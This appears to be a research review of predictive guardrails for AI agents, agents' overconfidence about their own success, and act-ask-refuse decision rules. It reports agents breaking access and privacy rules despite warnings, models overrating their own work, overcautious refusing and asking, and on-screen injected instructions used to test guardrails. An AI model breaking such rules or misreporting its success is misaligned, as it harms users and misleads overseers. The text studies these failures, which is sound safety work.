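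This test is harder than what a guardrail has to do because each prediction is about one exact action. If a model predicts that the agent will publish the names at its fourth action and the agent publishes them at its third, the model has both missed the real violation and raised a false alarm about the next action. The model also has to predict what the agent will do before the action in question. A warning that the agent will probably publish the names soon could still help someone decide whether to let it continue.

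Even a prediction about the next action can be wrong. In one recorded run, an agent obtained a prediction before filing a compliance report. The predictor detected no personal details in the report and estimated the risk at zero, so the agent filed it. The evaluator then recorded a violation of a rule about access to neighbouring cases. Zhao and colleagues discuss this run as an example of how agents use predictions, but the main problem was that the predictor missed the violation, since the agent followed its advice.

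### Replacing the forecast with irrelevant text

To find out whether the content of the predictions mattered, Zhao and colleagues altered them in the blocking arrangement. They deleted the explanation, damaged its key words, or replaced it with filler or irrelevant text, such as a remark that the workspace contained folders and documents. In another version, they inverted the whole forecast, so that a risky action appeared safe and a safe one appeared risky. These are some of the results for Qwen3.5-27B on the digital tasks:

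| What the system received | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted prediction | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of a sandbox test | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Replacing the prediction's explanation with irrelevant text preserved the whole safety gain and added 3.5 points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a safety gain doesn't show that the agent has made proper use of a prediction. That is right, but their test removed only the explanation. The system kept the original judgement of whether the action was risky, so it could still block the same kinds of action.

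More precisely, the results suggest that blocking can improve safety without an explanation, but the agent needs one to finish its work. An agent that learns only that its action is unacceptable has to guess what to change. If it knows that the report contains names, it can remove them and publish the rest. The 10.5-point drop in completion is consistent with this.

Like Qwen, GLM-5.3-Flash had higher safety scores and lower completion scores when the explanation was missing, irrelevant or damaged. Gemini-3.7-Flash got worse on both scores under the same conditions, so the explanation does seem to have helped it act safely.

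A safety score can be misleading on its own, because it deducts points for violations and an agent that does very little commits few of them. Most of the agent's actions are safe, so when the forecasts are inverted, the system blocks most of what the agent tries to do. In this condition, Gemini had a perfect safety score of 100 and a completion score of 4.7.

Reporting completion alongside safety exposes such cases. Counting the tasks that an agent completes safely is even better, because separate averages can hide the fact that it finishes some tasks and behaves safely in different ones. In the household results, GLM without predictions completed 98.7% of the tasks, but the evaluators could confirm that it had done so safely in only 28.3%.

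### Why a correct prediction can still precede a violation

In the sandbox version, the system ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and checked the actual result against the safety rules. Qwen scored about the same on safety as it did with ordinary predictions, and it still committed violations later. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that agents don't carry reliable information into their later decisions.

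However, the sandbox only shows the immediate effects of an action, and an action that is harmless now can make a later one dangerous. In the earlier example of the leaked file, moving the file to a workspace folder could pass every check, even though the agent would share it later. The rules that the system can check also may not cover every kind of harm. So a later violation doesn't prove that the agent ignored a correct prediction, because the prediction may not have covered the danger.

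Replacing ordinary predictions with sandbox results raised Gemini's safety score from 72.2 to 82.4 and its completion score from 88.2 to 89.7, but hardly changed GLM's scores. The sandbox improves both the advice the agent reads and the judgement about whether to block an action, so the experiment can't show which of them raised Gemini's scores.

One household run shows more clearly how a system can predict a hazard correctly and still allow the action. The agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug standing near a live power strip. The system blocked the action and advised the agent to switch off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulated strip had no working switch, and the agent then proposed pouring again. The predictor's output said that the strip was still live but that careful pouring could manage the danger, and it put the risk at 0.45. This was below the blocking threshold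 of 0.7, so the system let the agent pour, and the run failed its safety check.

Here the predictor found the hazard and the agent accepted the advice. But the advice couldn't work, and the system had no better response ready, such as moving the mug or asking a person. So a system can fail to use a correct prediction even when the agent cooperates.

### Why developers report better results

The developers of predictive guardrails report much stronger results. SafePred, for example, raised both rule-following and task completion. Chen and colleagues found that the share of tasks the agent completed within the rules rose from 22% to 34% on the desktop and from 51.2% to 96.4% on the web, so SafePred's good scores didn't come from the agent doing nothing.

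The choice of predictor is one likely reason for the disagreement. In SafePred's main tests, GPT-4o acted and Qwen3-Max, a newer and more capable model, made the predictions. In Zhao and colleagues' main tests, the same model did both, so its predictions probably gave the agent little new information. SafePred's own results also suggest that the predictor matters. GPT-4o completed 22% of the desktop tasks with no guardrail, 35% and 38% with the two strongest predictors, and 19% to 24% with four others, including small open-weight models. Chen and colleagues found that weaker predictors often wrongly flagged reasonable exploration as a serious risk.

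Using a different model as the predictor isn't enough, though. Zhao and colleagues also paired Qwen3.5-27B with predictions from Gemini-3.7-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and blocking then raised safety by only 2.7 and 3.7 points. Neither predictor is obviously much stronger than Qwen3.5-27B, so this doesn't settle whether a stronger one would help.

The dangers in the tasks also differed. All of SafePred's web tests, and many of its desktop tests, involved instructions that an attacker had planted on the screen. A checker can recognise such an instruction when it appears, without looking far ahead. Following the instruction also takes the agent away from its task, so one good warning can improve both safety and completion. In HarnessAudit, an agent may break an access rule while trying to do exactly what the user asked, so blocking that action is more likely to interfere with the task.

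Much of the gain on planted instructions is possible without prediction. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the structured safety rules, its rule-following on the web tasks rose from 54.8% to 89.3%. Completion stayed about the same, at 61.9% compared with 63.1%.

Another difference is that after a warning, SafePred gives the agent guidance and has it revise its plan. Chen and colleagues separately tested several guardrails on only labelling recorded web actions as safe or unsafe. SafePred was right 90.6% of the time, compared with 89.5% and 89.4% for two guardrails that don't predict consequences. One of those two, HarmonyGuard, also used Qwen3-Max in the live tests, where SafePred beat it by 4.7 points on rule-following and 21.4 points on completion. Slightly better recognition of danger can't easily explain so large a gain in completion, so most of that gain probably comes from the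 guidance and the new plan.

Chen and colleagues tried to measure the value of prediction by removing parts of SafePred on the 44 desktop tasks with long-term risks. Without long-term prediction, rule-following was 93%, compared with 100% for the full system, a difference of three tasks. Completion was 22.7%, compared with the corrected figure of 25%, a difference of one task. A language model judged both measures, which adds some uncertainty to differences this small.

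DreamGuard addresses the gap between prediction and action differently, by using thresholds to decide whether an action goes ahead. The agent can't skip the check or override a warning, so the main remaining weakness is a wrong prediction. Lin and colleagues also gave DreamGuard's running summary of the agent's work a fixed size, so it doesn't have to reread a growing history, which is why checks by large language models require so much computation.

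However, the agent gets no written forecast, and the published algorithm stops at the first action that DreamGuard holds or blocks. DreamGuard would keep an agent from publishing the unredacted report, but someone else would have to work out that the names were the problem.

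## How well do language-model agents predict their own success?

The simplest way to estimate whether a language-model agent will succeed is to ask it, which takes a single short reply and no world model. In three recent studies, agents gave such estimates before starting work, and every model tested overestimated its success on average.

### Estimates made in advance

Barkan and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, on 1,140 short Python tasks. They asked each model how likely it was to solve a task, warned it that failing after a confident answer would have serious consequences, and separately had it write the program. All the Llama, GPT and Claude models overestimated their success rates, though most gave somewhat higher estimates to the tasks they could solve. More capable models generally weren't better at predicting their own success. Claude models were a partial exception, since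 the more capable ones were less overconfident and seemed better at distinguishing tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. Most of these were still worse at making that distinction than several GPT and Llama models.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested three models on longer jobs that an agent does by typing commands, such as configuring a system or repairing a code project. GLM-5.2 is a large model, and the other two are small enough to run on a personal device. The tasks were 100 from the TBLite test and 89 harder ones from Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone, then attempted every task up to 32 times, which measures its real chance of success much better than a single attempt would.

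| Model | TBLite: predicted | TBLite: actual | Terminal-Bench: predicted | Terminal-Bench: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 77% | 62% |
| Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 56% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 63% | 22% |

Suvarna and colleagues conclude that small models are worse at anticipating their own success. But on TBLite, the three models' average predictions are within 9 points of each other, while their actual success rates differ by up to 31 points. GLM-5.2 is less overconfident there mainly because it solves more tasks, which leaves less room to overestimate. On one Terminal-Bench task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

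On TBLite, the models' Brier scores (lower is better) were 0.21 for GLM-5.2, 0.30 for Tmax-9B and 0.40 for Qwen3.5-9B. Each would have scored better by ignoring the task and always predicting its own average success rate, which would have given scores of about 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24. The models could not have known those averages beforehand, though someone with a log of their past runs would know them.

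### Nine contracts in a row

Barkan and colleagues tested whether an agent that can see its own record corrects itself. They offered models a series of nine contracts, each for one programming task. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. Before each decision, the model could see all the earlier offers, its own answers and their results, and it was instructed to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

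The tasks came from 271 that every tested model could solve and 193 that none could. Two models released later, GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, got slightly adjusted sets. Solvable and unsolvable tasks can be ordered in 2⁹ = 512 ways across nine contracts, and the experiment used each order once, so half the tasks offered were solvable. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average, as would one that declined every contract. A model with perfect foresight would earn an average of 50 cents per contract.

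GPT 4.1 learned almost nothing from its losses, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. Its AUROC didn't improve, so it hadn't become better at recognising which tasks it could do. Its estimates of success fell only modestly, but Barkan and colleagues found it risk-averse, so that drop was enough to make it turn down many more contracts. The other Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 also earned much more by the end, but every model was still overconfident.

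Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, and that the estimates were the problem. If a model's chance of success is *p*, its expected profit is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 dollars, so a model maximizing average profit should accept whenever *p* is above 50%. Such a model will accept if it estimates an 80% chance of success, but if its true chance is 40%, it will lose 20 cents on average.

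To check for this kind of consistency, they looked for an acceptance threshold that separated each model's accepted contracts from its declined ones, allowing the threshold to change with the model's winnings. These thresholds reproduced nearly all the decisions. They then worked out how much each model seemed to value money. At the threshold *p*ₜ, a rational agent is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

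*p*ₜ *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*ₜ) *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*)

where *u*(*w*) is the value it puts on having winnings of *w* dollars. For example, set *u*(0) = 0 and *u*(1) = 1. If a model with no winnings accepts only above 80%, then *u*(−1) = −4, so losing a dollar is four times as bad for it as winning one is good. All the models appeared averse to risk in this sense.

This is weaker evidence of rationality than it sounds. Each model wrote its estimate and then its decision in the same reply, so it may simply have matched the decision to the number it had just written. A model that accepts nearly everything would also have a low threshold. Barkan and colleagues add that every model's value function rises with its winnings, as a rational agent's should, but their equation guarantees this. It can be rearranged as *p*ₜ[*u*(*w* + 1) − *u*(*w*)] = (1 − *p*ₜ)[*u*(*w*) − *u*(*w* − 1)], so if one extra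 dollar has a positive value, every other dollar must too.

The high thresholds may also arise because the models discount their own inflated estimates. A model that estimates an 80% chance of success but acts as if the chance were 50% would look averse to risk, and the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations. Someone who reads only the stated percentage could be worse informed than someone who watches which jobs the agent turns down.

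### Does working on the task improve the estimate?

Barkan and colleagues expected an agent's estimates of its own success to improve as it read the code and tried changes. They tested ten models on 499 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, in which an agent repairs a reported fault in a software project. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls, and it gave a new estimate after each call and a final one after submitting its work. Its instructions were to treat the accuracy of these estimates as more important than solving the task.

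For six of the ten models, the estimate after handing in the work was not significantly better at separating successes from failures than the one after the first tool call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would solve, which improved their discrimination at first, but it also rose slowly on the tasks they would fail, and their discrimination ended up below where it had started. Most of the OpenAI models discriminated a little better as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident.

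Models that reason privately before answering did no better than models that don't, and some did worse. Barkan and colleagues had expected them to do better, because they thought training in reasoning would encourage models to notice and correct their mistakes. But they tested only four reasoning models, two of them limited to 4,096 tokens of reasoning, so more reasoning might still help.

Kaddour and colleagues asked the same question with a separate agent as the assessor. Their 100 tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical repair changes 107 lines across about four files. These are the average estimates:

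| When the assessor made the estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| *Actual success rate* | *35%* | *22%* | *27%* |

Here, confidence fell during the work and jumped back up once there was a finished repair to look at. The estimates fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. With Claude, they fell slightly more in successful runs, by 46 points compared with 38. Cancelling every run whose estimate dropped sharply would therefore have stopped successful runs about as readily as failing ones. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point, although this result is based on only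 22 successes.

Confidence rose during the work in one study and fell in the other, even though both included Claude models. The difference may come from how the researchers asked. Barkan and colleagues had the working agent rate its own progress, while Kaddour and colleagues had another agent read an unfinished job and look for signs of confusion, which most unfinished jobs probably contain. The tasks and the exact models also differed.

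Estimates made before the work had AUROCs of 0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude, compared with 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55 for estimates made afterwards. The assessors seemed to do better with less information, but there were so few successes that the uncertainty is large. Claude's 95% interval runs from 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and from 0.42 to 0.67 after it. All three models scored higher before the work, but even if timing made no difference, all three would differ in the same direction about a quarter of the time.

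Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a finished repair makes the assessor more confident because it looks plausible. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work began, the assessor estimated a 45% chance of success, because the agent would have to know the exact name of an option in another program without being able to look it up. After seeing the tidy finished code, the assessor raised its estimate to 82%, but the repair failed.

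### Asking for bugs

If plausible code misleads assessors, prompting them to be more critical might help. Kaddour and colleagues told assessors to look for bugs, edge cases and gaps before giving an estimate, instead of asking only whether the repair was correct. The average estimates dropped to 61% for GPT, 62% for Gemini and 47% for Claude. These were still far too high, but more accurate than those from ordinary reviews. The average cost of a review rose from $0.23 to $0.52.

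In one case, a repair to a library catalogue was supposed to make a new identifier appear in search results. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer traced the data further, found that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%. The repair failed. In another case, though, a bug-hunting reviewer had only minor concerns about a repair and gave it 85%, and that repair also failed.

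There are two ways that a hunt for bugs could improve calibration. It could turn up real faults, which would lower the estimates for bad repairs in particular. Or it could make the assessor gloomier about everything. Since most of these repairs fail, knocking the same amount off every estimate brings the average closer to the truth, even if the assessor has learned nothing about any single repair. Kaddour and colleagues compared the size of the drop on good and bad repairs:

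| Model | Drop on successful repairs | Drop on failed repairs | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Looking for bugs lowered GPT's estimates of success in general. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for the repairs that failed, so the search seems to have found real problems. Neither difference was statistically significant, however, so both could be due to chance.

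### What recalibration can fix

A uniform drop is something that anyone with a record of past results can produce without paying for a second review. Platt scaling, the adjustment that Cao and colleagues used on their robots, replaces an estimate *s* with

1 / (1 + e^−(*as* + *b*))

and chooses *a* and *b* to fit past outcomes as closely as possible. When Kaddour and colleagues applied it to GPT's ordinary reviews, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01. The bug hunt had only brought it down to 0.30.

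But if *a* is positive, the formula keeps the estimates in the same order, so GPT's AUROC stays at 0.58. With discrimination that weak, most of the recalibrated estimates must be close to 35%, GPT's overall success rate. Like robot A's constant 50%, such estimates can help somebody predict how many repairs will need redoing, but not which ones.

A correction also has to suit the situation where it is used. Suvarna and colleagues found that three models were overconfident by 13, 22 and 38 points on TBLite and by 15, 24 and 41 points on the harder test, so subtracting the TBLite figures from the estimates on the harder test would have left average errors of only 2 or 3 points. Corrections transfer less well between different stages of a run. Kaddour and colleagues found that Claude's average estimate was 37 points too high before the run and 10 points too low three quarters of the way through,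 so a correction fitted at one of those stages would make the average estimate at the other worse.

Asking more models doesn't fix much. In 87% of cases, the three assessors in that study agreed before the work about whether a repair would succeed, but only 13% of those agreements were correct. Favouritism toward their own work isn't the main cause of the models' optimism. In a small comparison with 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's repairs higher than Gemini's, and each was overconfident about the other's work as well as its own.

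Taking the higher of the estimates made before and after the work gave AUROCs of 0.68 for GPT and 0.65 for Claude, the highest of any method for those models, but also the worst overconfidence, at 44 and 46 points. Recalibration can remove the overconfidence but can't improve the ranking, so it makes sense to pick the method that ranks best and then recalibrate its estimates. With only 100 tasks, it isn't certain that this combination ranks best.

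### When a good ranking isn't self-knowledge

Robot B's AUROC of 0.90 came entirely from identifying which of the two storerooms was harder. It estimated a 90% chance of success before each of its 50 trips to the one that was usually open, of which 45 succeeded and 5 failed. Because the estimate never varied, its AUROC for those trips alone is 0.50, which is no better than chance at predicting which trips would fail.

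The same thing can happen with language models. In the contract experiment, either all the models could solve a given task or none could. A model could therefore earn money by identifying tasks that are hard for language models in general, without any information about its own particular abilities.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) describes another problem with tests in which an agent states its confidence at every step. Researchers often pool the steps, comparing every step of the successful runs with every step of the failed ones. Failed runs tend to be longer, so most of the late steps belong to failures. Suppose that successful runs take 10 steps and failed ones take 40. A rule that starts out confident and becomes a little less so at each step would have an AUROC of about 0.88, even though it uses only the step number.

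Hathidara tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, in the simulated household ALFWorld. The model's stated confidence predicted success with a pooled AUROC of 0.740, but counting steps scored higher, at 0.817. When Hathidara compared only the first three steps of each run, counting steps did no better than chance, while the model's confidence scored 0.689.

Hathidara therefore measures three abilities separately:

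- *Between tasks:* does the agent give higher confidence to the tasks it is more likely to complete?
- *Within a task:* when it attempts the same task several times, is it more confident in the attempts that succeed?
- *Within a task, at the same step:* is that still true when the attempts have all gone on for equally long?

Somebody deciding which jobs to give an agent mostly needs to rank tasks, while deciding whether to let an attempt continue requires distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Barkan and colleagues compared estimates across tasks after the same number of tool calls, so differences in the number of steps can't explain their results on SWE-Bench. Differences in task difficulty still could, and the researchers couldn't remove them with only one attempt per task.

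### Training an agent on real outcomes

Earlier training methods mostly rewarded a model for judging whether its current answer or step was right. Hathidara trained the agent to predict whether the whole run would succeed. In each of 120 rounds, it tried four tasks six times each, and at every step it wrote down an action and its confidence that the run would end in success. Once the outcome was known, each step earned a reward for its confidence *c*:

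reward = 1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

where *Y* is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. On average, an agent earns most from this rule by stating its true chance. If that chance is 20%, saying 20% earns an average of 0.84 and saying 80% earns 0.48. Four versions of the training used this reward or a reweighted form of it, each with an extra term that affected how widely the estimates spread.

The agent's calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Hathidara acknowledges that much of this improvement came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Its average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and only about 6% of the steps belonged to successful runs.

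Discrimination also improved, with the pooled AUROC over the first three steps rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. A version trained only to write its confidence in the right format reached 0.71. The improvement came from better separating hard tasks from easy ones. In a check on 64 tasks with randomness switched off, the untrained agent gave an estimate of exactly 50% at the first step of every task, and it could tell hard tasks from easy ones only after some feedback. The trained agent could do this to some extent at its first step, before any feedback from the environment.

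The trained agent did not learn to tell which attempt at a given task would succeed. None of the four versions met the target Hathidara set in advance for this ability. The evidence is limited because the comparisons use only 7 to 13 tasks in which both the trained and the untrained agent had some successes and some failures.

The training did little to help the agent choose among tasks. If the agent attempted only the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence, its success rate would be about 36% without the training and 35% to 36% with it, because the untrained agent already ranked whole tasks well after a few steps. The training helped more in picking out the most promising early steps. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful runs rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

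In a second text game, TextWorld, the trained agent did get better at distinguishing attempts at the same task during the first few steps. Hathidara couldn't establish whether the outcome reward had caused this or the agent had just learned to state its confidence more reliably. In an online-shopping simulation, the agent succeeded in under 2% of runs, too few to judge.

The paper's most striking figure comes from a separate experiment on recorded runs, in which the most confident 10% of steps succeeded about 4.3 times as often as average. In two of the three environments, however, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output ranked steps better than the trained confidence did. After Hathidara removed the influence of step number and output length, the trained confidence still had AUROCs of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, while the untrained confidence was near chance.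 So the training did teach the agent something about its chances of success, but less than the 4.3 figure suggests.

A language model picks each word from a range of candidates, and the spread of their probabilities measures its uncertainty. In those recordings, the untrained model's spread predicted success better than its stated percentage in all three environments, with AUROCs of 0.74, 0.67 and 0.81 against 0.52, 0.58 and 0.46. This suggests that the information was already present in the probabilities before training. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) goes further by training a classifier on the internal representations of small coding models at the moments when they choose an action. This requires access to the model's internals, which most users of commercial models don't have.

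### What is known about newer models

The newest models that Barkan and colleagues tested were GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Kaddour and colleagues used GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Developers have since replaced all of these with more capable models. Hathidara's Qwen2.5 models are older and much weaker still. GLM-5.2 is the most capable recent model for which any of these studies compares advance estimates with real success rates. Comparable figures for models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are hard to find.

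The system cards that developers publish with their models touch on related questions. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model often says it can't introspect reliably. These statements come from a welfare assessment and don't show that the model can forecast its own success. The card for Mythos 5.1 compares how often models decline to answer factual questions. Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct answers and more incorrect ones. Knowing when to decline is a related skill, but an agent's task can fail for many reasons besides missing knowledge.

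Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 to predict how long a task would take them, and most of the forecasts were too long. They didn't ask these two models to estimate their chance of success. In preliminary work with slightly older models, agents tried to rebuild a program from scratch and then scored themselves. The true score was the share of hidden tests the new program passed.

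Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by an average of 20 points, and the scores they gave themselves had little to do with how well they had done. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated its work, sometimes giving itself a score in the mid-90s for a program that passed fewer than half the tests. Opus 5 usually underrated its work, giving itself 86 for programs that scored 99.5 and 96.7.

This might be the first sign of a model that isn't overconfident, but the evidence is weak because Opus 5 passed about 97% of the tests on average, so it couldn't have overrated itself by more than about 3 points on average. Tasks that a model fails badly are a better test of whether it can judge its own work. When the two newer models had to rebuild PHP, a large programming language, both realised that it had gone badly but still guessed a score of around 70, when the real scores were 7 and 14.5.

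## When should the agent act, ask or refuse?

Once the nurse hears that the robot has a 60% chance of fetching the dressings, she still has to decide whether to send it. That depends on how much a success would help, how much a failure would cost, and what happens if the robot stays on the ward. Call the benefit of a success B, the loss from a failure C and the value of refusing R. If p is the probability of success, then

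expected value of acting = pB − (1 − p)C

The robot should act when this is greater than R, which means when

p > (C + R) / (B + C)

Suppose a success earns 10 points and a failure loses 20, because the nurse waits for dressings that never arrive and nobody else is looking for them. With a 60% chance of success, acting has an expected value of −2 points (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20). If refusing scores 0, the robot should act only when its chance of success is above 67%, so here it should refuse.

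Refusing does no harm only if someone else can easily fetch the dressings or the patient can do without them. If a wound will go undressed, R might be −5, which lowers the threshold to 50%. The robot should then go, because its expected score is −2 if it goes and −5 if it refuses.

| Value of refusing (R) | Threshold | Best choice at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | Refuse |
| −2 | 60% | No difference |
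| −5 | 50% | Act |
| −20 | 0% | Act |

In the last row, refusing is as bad as failing, so any chance of success is worth taking. Refusing is not always the safe choice. A developer who programs a robot to refuse whenever it is in doubt assumes that doing nothing harms nobody.

### Who should set the values?

The robot can estimate p from its records, but B, C and R are judgements about what matters to people. The nurse knows how badly the patient needs the dressings and whether a porter is free, so she is best placed to supply B and R. The hospital is better placed to set C, which includes harm to people who didn't give the instruction, such as a visitor the robot might knock over.

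Both the hospital and the nurse could set these values badly in predictable ways. A hospital that has to answer for accidents may count every collision but overlook the wounds that went undressed. A nurse who learns that the robot refuses less often when she calls an errand urgent may start calling them all urgent. The hospital could reasonably set C and a minimum probability of success, and let the nurse adjust B and R within those limits.

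The nurse doesn't need an exact value for R. At 60%, the decision changes when R is −2, so she only has to judge whether going without the dressings would be more than a fifth as bad as a success would be good. If she is sure it would be much worse than that, she can send the robot without working out whether R is −5 or −8.

### What a question is worth

The robot could also phone the porter and ask whether the door is unlocked. If it is, the chance of success is 80% and going has an expected value of 4 points (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20). If it is locked, the robot refuses and gets 0. The door is unlocked three times in four, so the expected value of calling first is 3 points (0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0), compared with 0 for refusing straight away. The robot should call if the call and the delay together reduce its score by less than 3 points.

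When refusing loses 5 points, calling first has an expected score of 1.75 points (0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 5), and the best choice without calling has an expected score of −2. The call is now worth making if its own penalty is less than 3.75 points.

These figures assume that the porter is always right. If he is wrong one time in ten, whatever state the door is in, the call is worth only 2.2 points when refusing carries no penalty.

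A question is not worth asking if no answer could change the decision. Even if the robot confirmed that the lift works, its chance of success would stay below 67%, so if refusing carries no penalty, it would refuse whatever the answer. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, built a test around a similar rule. An agent should act if one action is acceptable under every possible reading of the request. For example, if "the dressings" could mean small or large ones and one box holds both, the robot should bring the box. If each reading is feasible but no single action suits them all, the agent should ask. If the request is impossible, it should propose the permitted change to the constraints with the smallest penalty. The models they tested could recognise requests that needed a question or a change, but they still asked or proposed changes when they already had good grounds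 to act.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces this calculation to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model agents. The agent lists what the user might want and assigns each possibility a probability. For each question it could ask, it simulates the possible answers, updates the probabilities and calculates how much its final choice would improve on average. It asks the question with the largest gain after subtracting the burden on the user, and stops asking when no question has a positive net gain.

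This method takes the stakes into account, unlike a rule that has the agent ask whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level. Dong and colleagues made a correct medical diagnosis worth 10 points and a correct guess at an animal worth 1, so the same improvement in accuracy justifies ten times as much questioning in the medical task. Across four kinds of task and several point penalties for asking a question, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons.

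Someone still has to supply the benefits and the penalty for asking a question, although Dong and colleagues describe the method as parameter-free. The agent also considers only one question at a time. If the storeroom had two doors that are usually locked, learning about either one alone might not change the decision, in which case the agent would stop asking before it discovered that both were open.

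An agent can also ask somebody to take over. Lin and colleagues, in their survey of uncertainty in language-model agents, give the rule that the agent should hand over when its expected loss is greater than the expert's expected loss plus a penalty for asking. A porter with a key who succeeds 95% of the time would be worth 8.5 points on this errand. If we deduct 4 points for his time, sending him is worth 4.5, which is more than asking him about the door is worth. If we deduct 7, it is better to ask him about the door and let the robot go.

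### What overconfidence costs

All of these choices depend on p. Suppose an agent reports a 77% chance of success when the true chance is 22%. Gemini 3 Pro overrated its finished repairs by this much in Kaddour and colleagues' study. With the storeroom values and R = 0, the agent acts and expects to gain 3.1 points, but it loses 13.4 points on average (0.22 × 10 − 0.78 × 20). Even if refusing lost 5 points, acting would be worse by 8.4 points.

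Small errors near the threshold do little damage. The average loss from choosing wrongly is (B + C) times the distance between the true probability and the threshold. An agent that reports 70% when the true probability is 65% also acts when it should refuse, but it loses only half a point on average.

Overconfidence also makes an agent undervalue questions. If the robot wrongly believes that the door is unlocked 95% of the time, it will estimate its chance of success at 76% and value the porter's answer at 1 point instead of 3. If calling the porter deducts 2 points, the robot will set off without asking. Dong and colleagues' method has the same weakness, because its probabilities come from the language model.

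### Refusals that don't depend on the odds

Some instructions are wrong to follow even if the robot is certain to succeed. If the nurse tells it to take dressings reserved for another ward, succeeding causes the harm. No value of C will prevent this, because C counts only when the robot fails. Somebody could lower B instead, but it is simpler to check whether the robot is allowed to do the task before estimating whether it will succeed.

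Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, list five conditions that must hold before a robot accepts an instruction:

- *Knowledge:* does it know how to do the task?
- *Capacity:* is it physically able to do it, both now and normally?
- *Priority and timing:* can it do the task right now?
- *Social role:* does its role oblige it to do this for this person?
- *Permissibility:* would the task break any rule about how it should behave?

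The first three affect p, although the third also depends on what else the robot has to do. The last two are separate from p.

Their system turns the conditions into a sequence of checks. It first checks whether the person wants the robot to do something, then whether the robot has a script or plan for it. Next, the robot adopts the goal if it has an obligation to pursue it and no permission to leave it undone. A supervisor can create obligations for ordinary tasks, but some tasks are reserved for an administrator. The robot may leave a task undone if the task could harm someone, including the robot itself. Finally, the system checks whether the goal has failed, and if so, why. Each check has its own reply, such as "Sorry, I do not know how to do that."

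In a demonstration, a person tells a Nao robot standing near the edge of a surface to walk forward. Its sonar finds nothing to stand on, and it refuses because "there is no support ahead." The person repeats the command, and this time the robot refuses before trying, because it now believes that walking forward is unsafe. The person says, "I will catch you." The robot accepts this as an exception to its safety rule and walks forward at the next command.

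Because the robot explained why it refused, the person knew what to offer. But the robot accepted the promise without checking it, and would presumably have walked off the edge for somebody who was lying or standing too far away. A safer version would treat the promise as an assumption and check it where possible. Briggs and Scheutz present the demonstration as a proof of concept. They wrote the explanations by hand and left systematic testing to future work.

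*Designing for Doubt* (2026) gives a related list of problems for software agents, with a response to each. If a required detail is missing, such as the amount of a payroll adjustment, the agent should ask for that detail by name. If it can't confirm something it needs to know, such as whether the last step worked, it should pause. It should also pause before any step that would create a real commitment the user hasn't clearly approved. A flat refusal is rarely the right response to these problems, because all three can be fixed.

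### Actions that can't be undone

Some failures are worse than others, which a single C cannot represent. A locked door may waste only a short trip, but if the robot drops the last box of dressings in a puddle, nobody can use them. Suppose that a locked door loses 2 points and any other failure still loses 20. Going to look is then worth 2.5 points (0.60 × 10 − 0.15 × 20 − 0.25 × 2), so the robot should go even if refusing carries no penalty. Phoning the porter first is worth 3 points before counting the call itself, so the call is worth making only if it takes away less than half a point.

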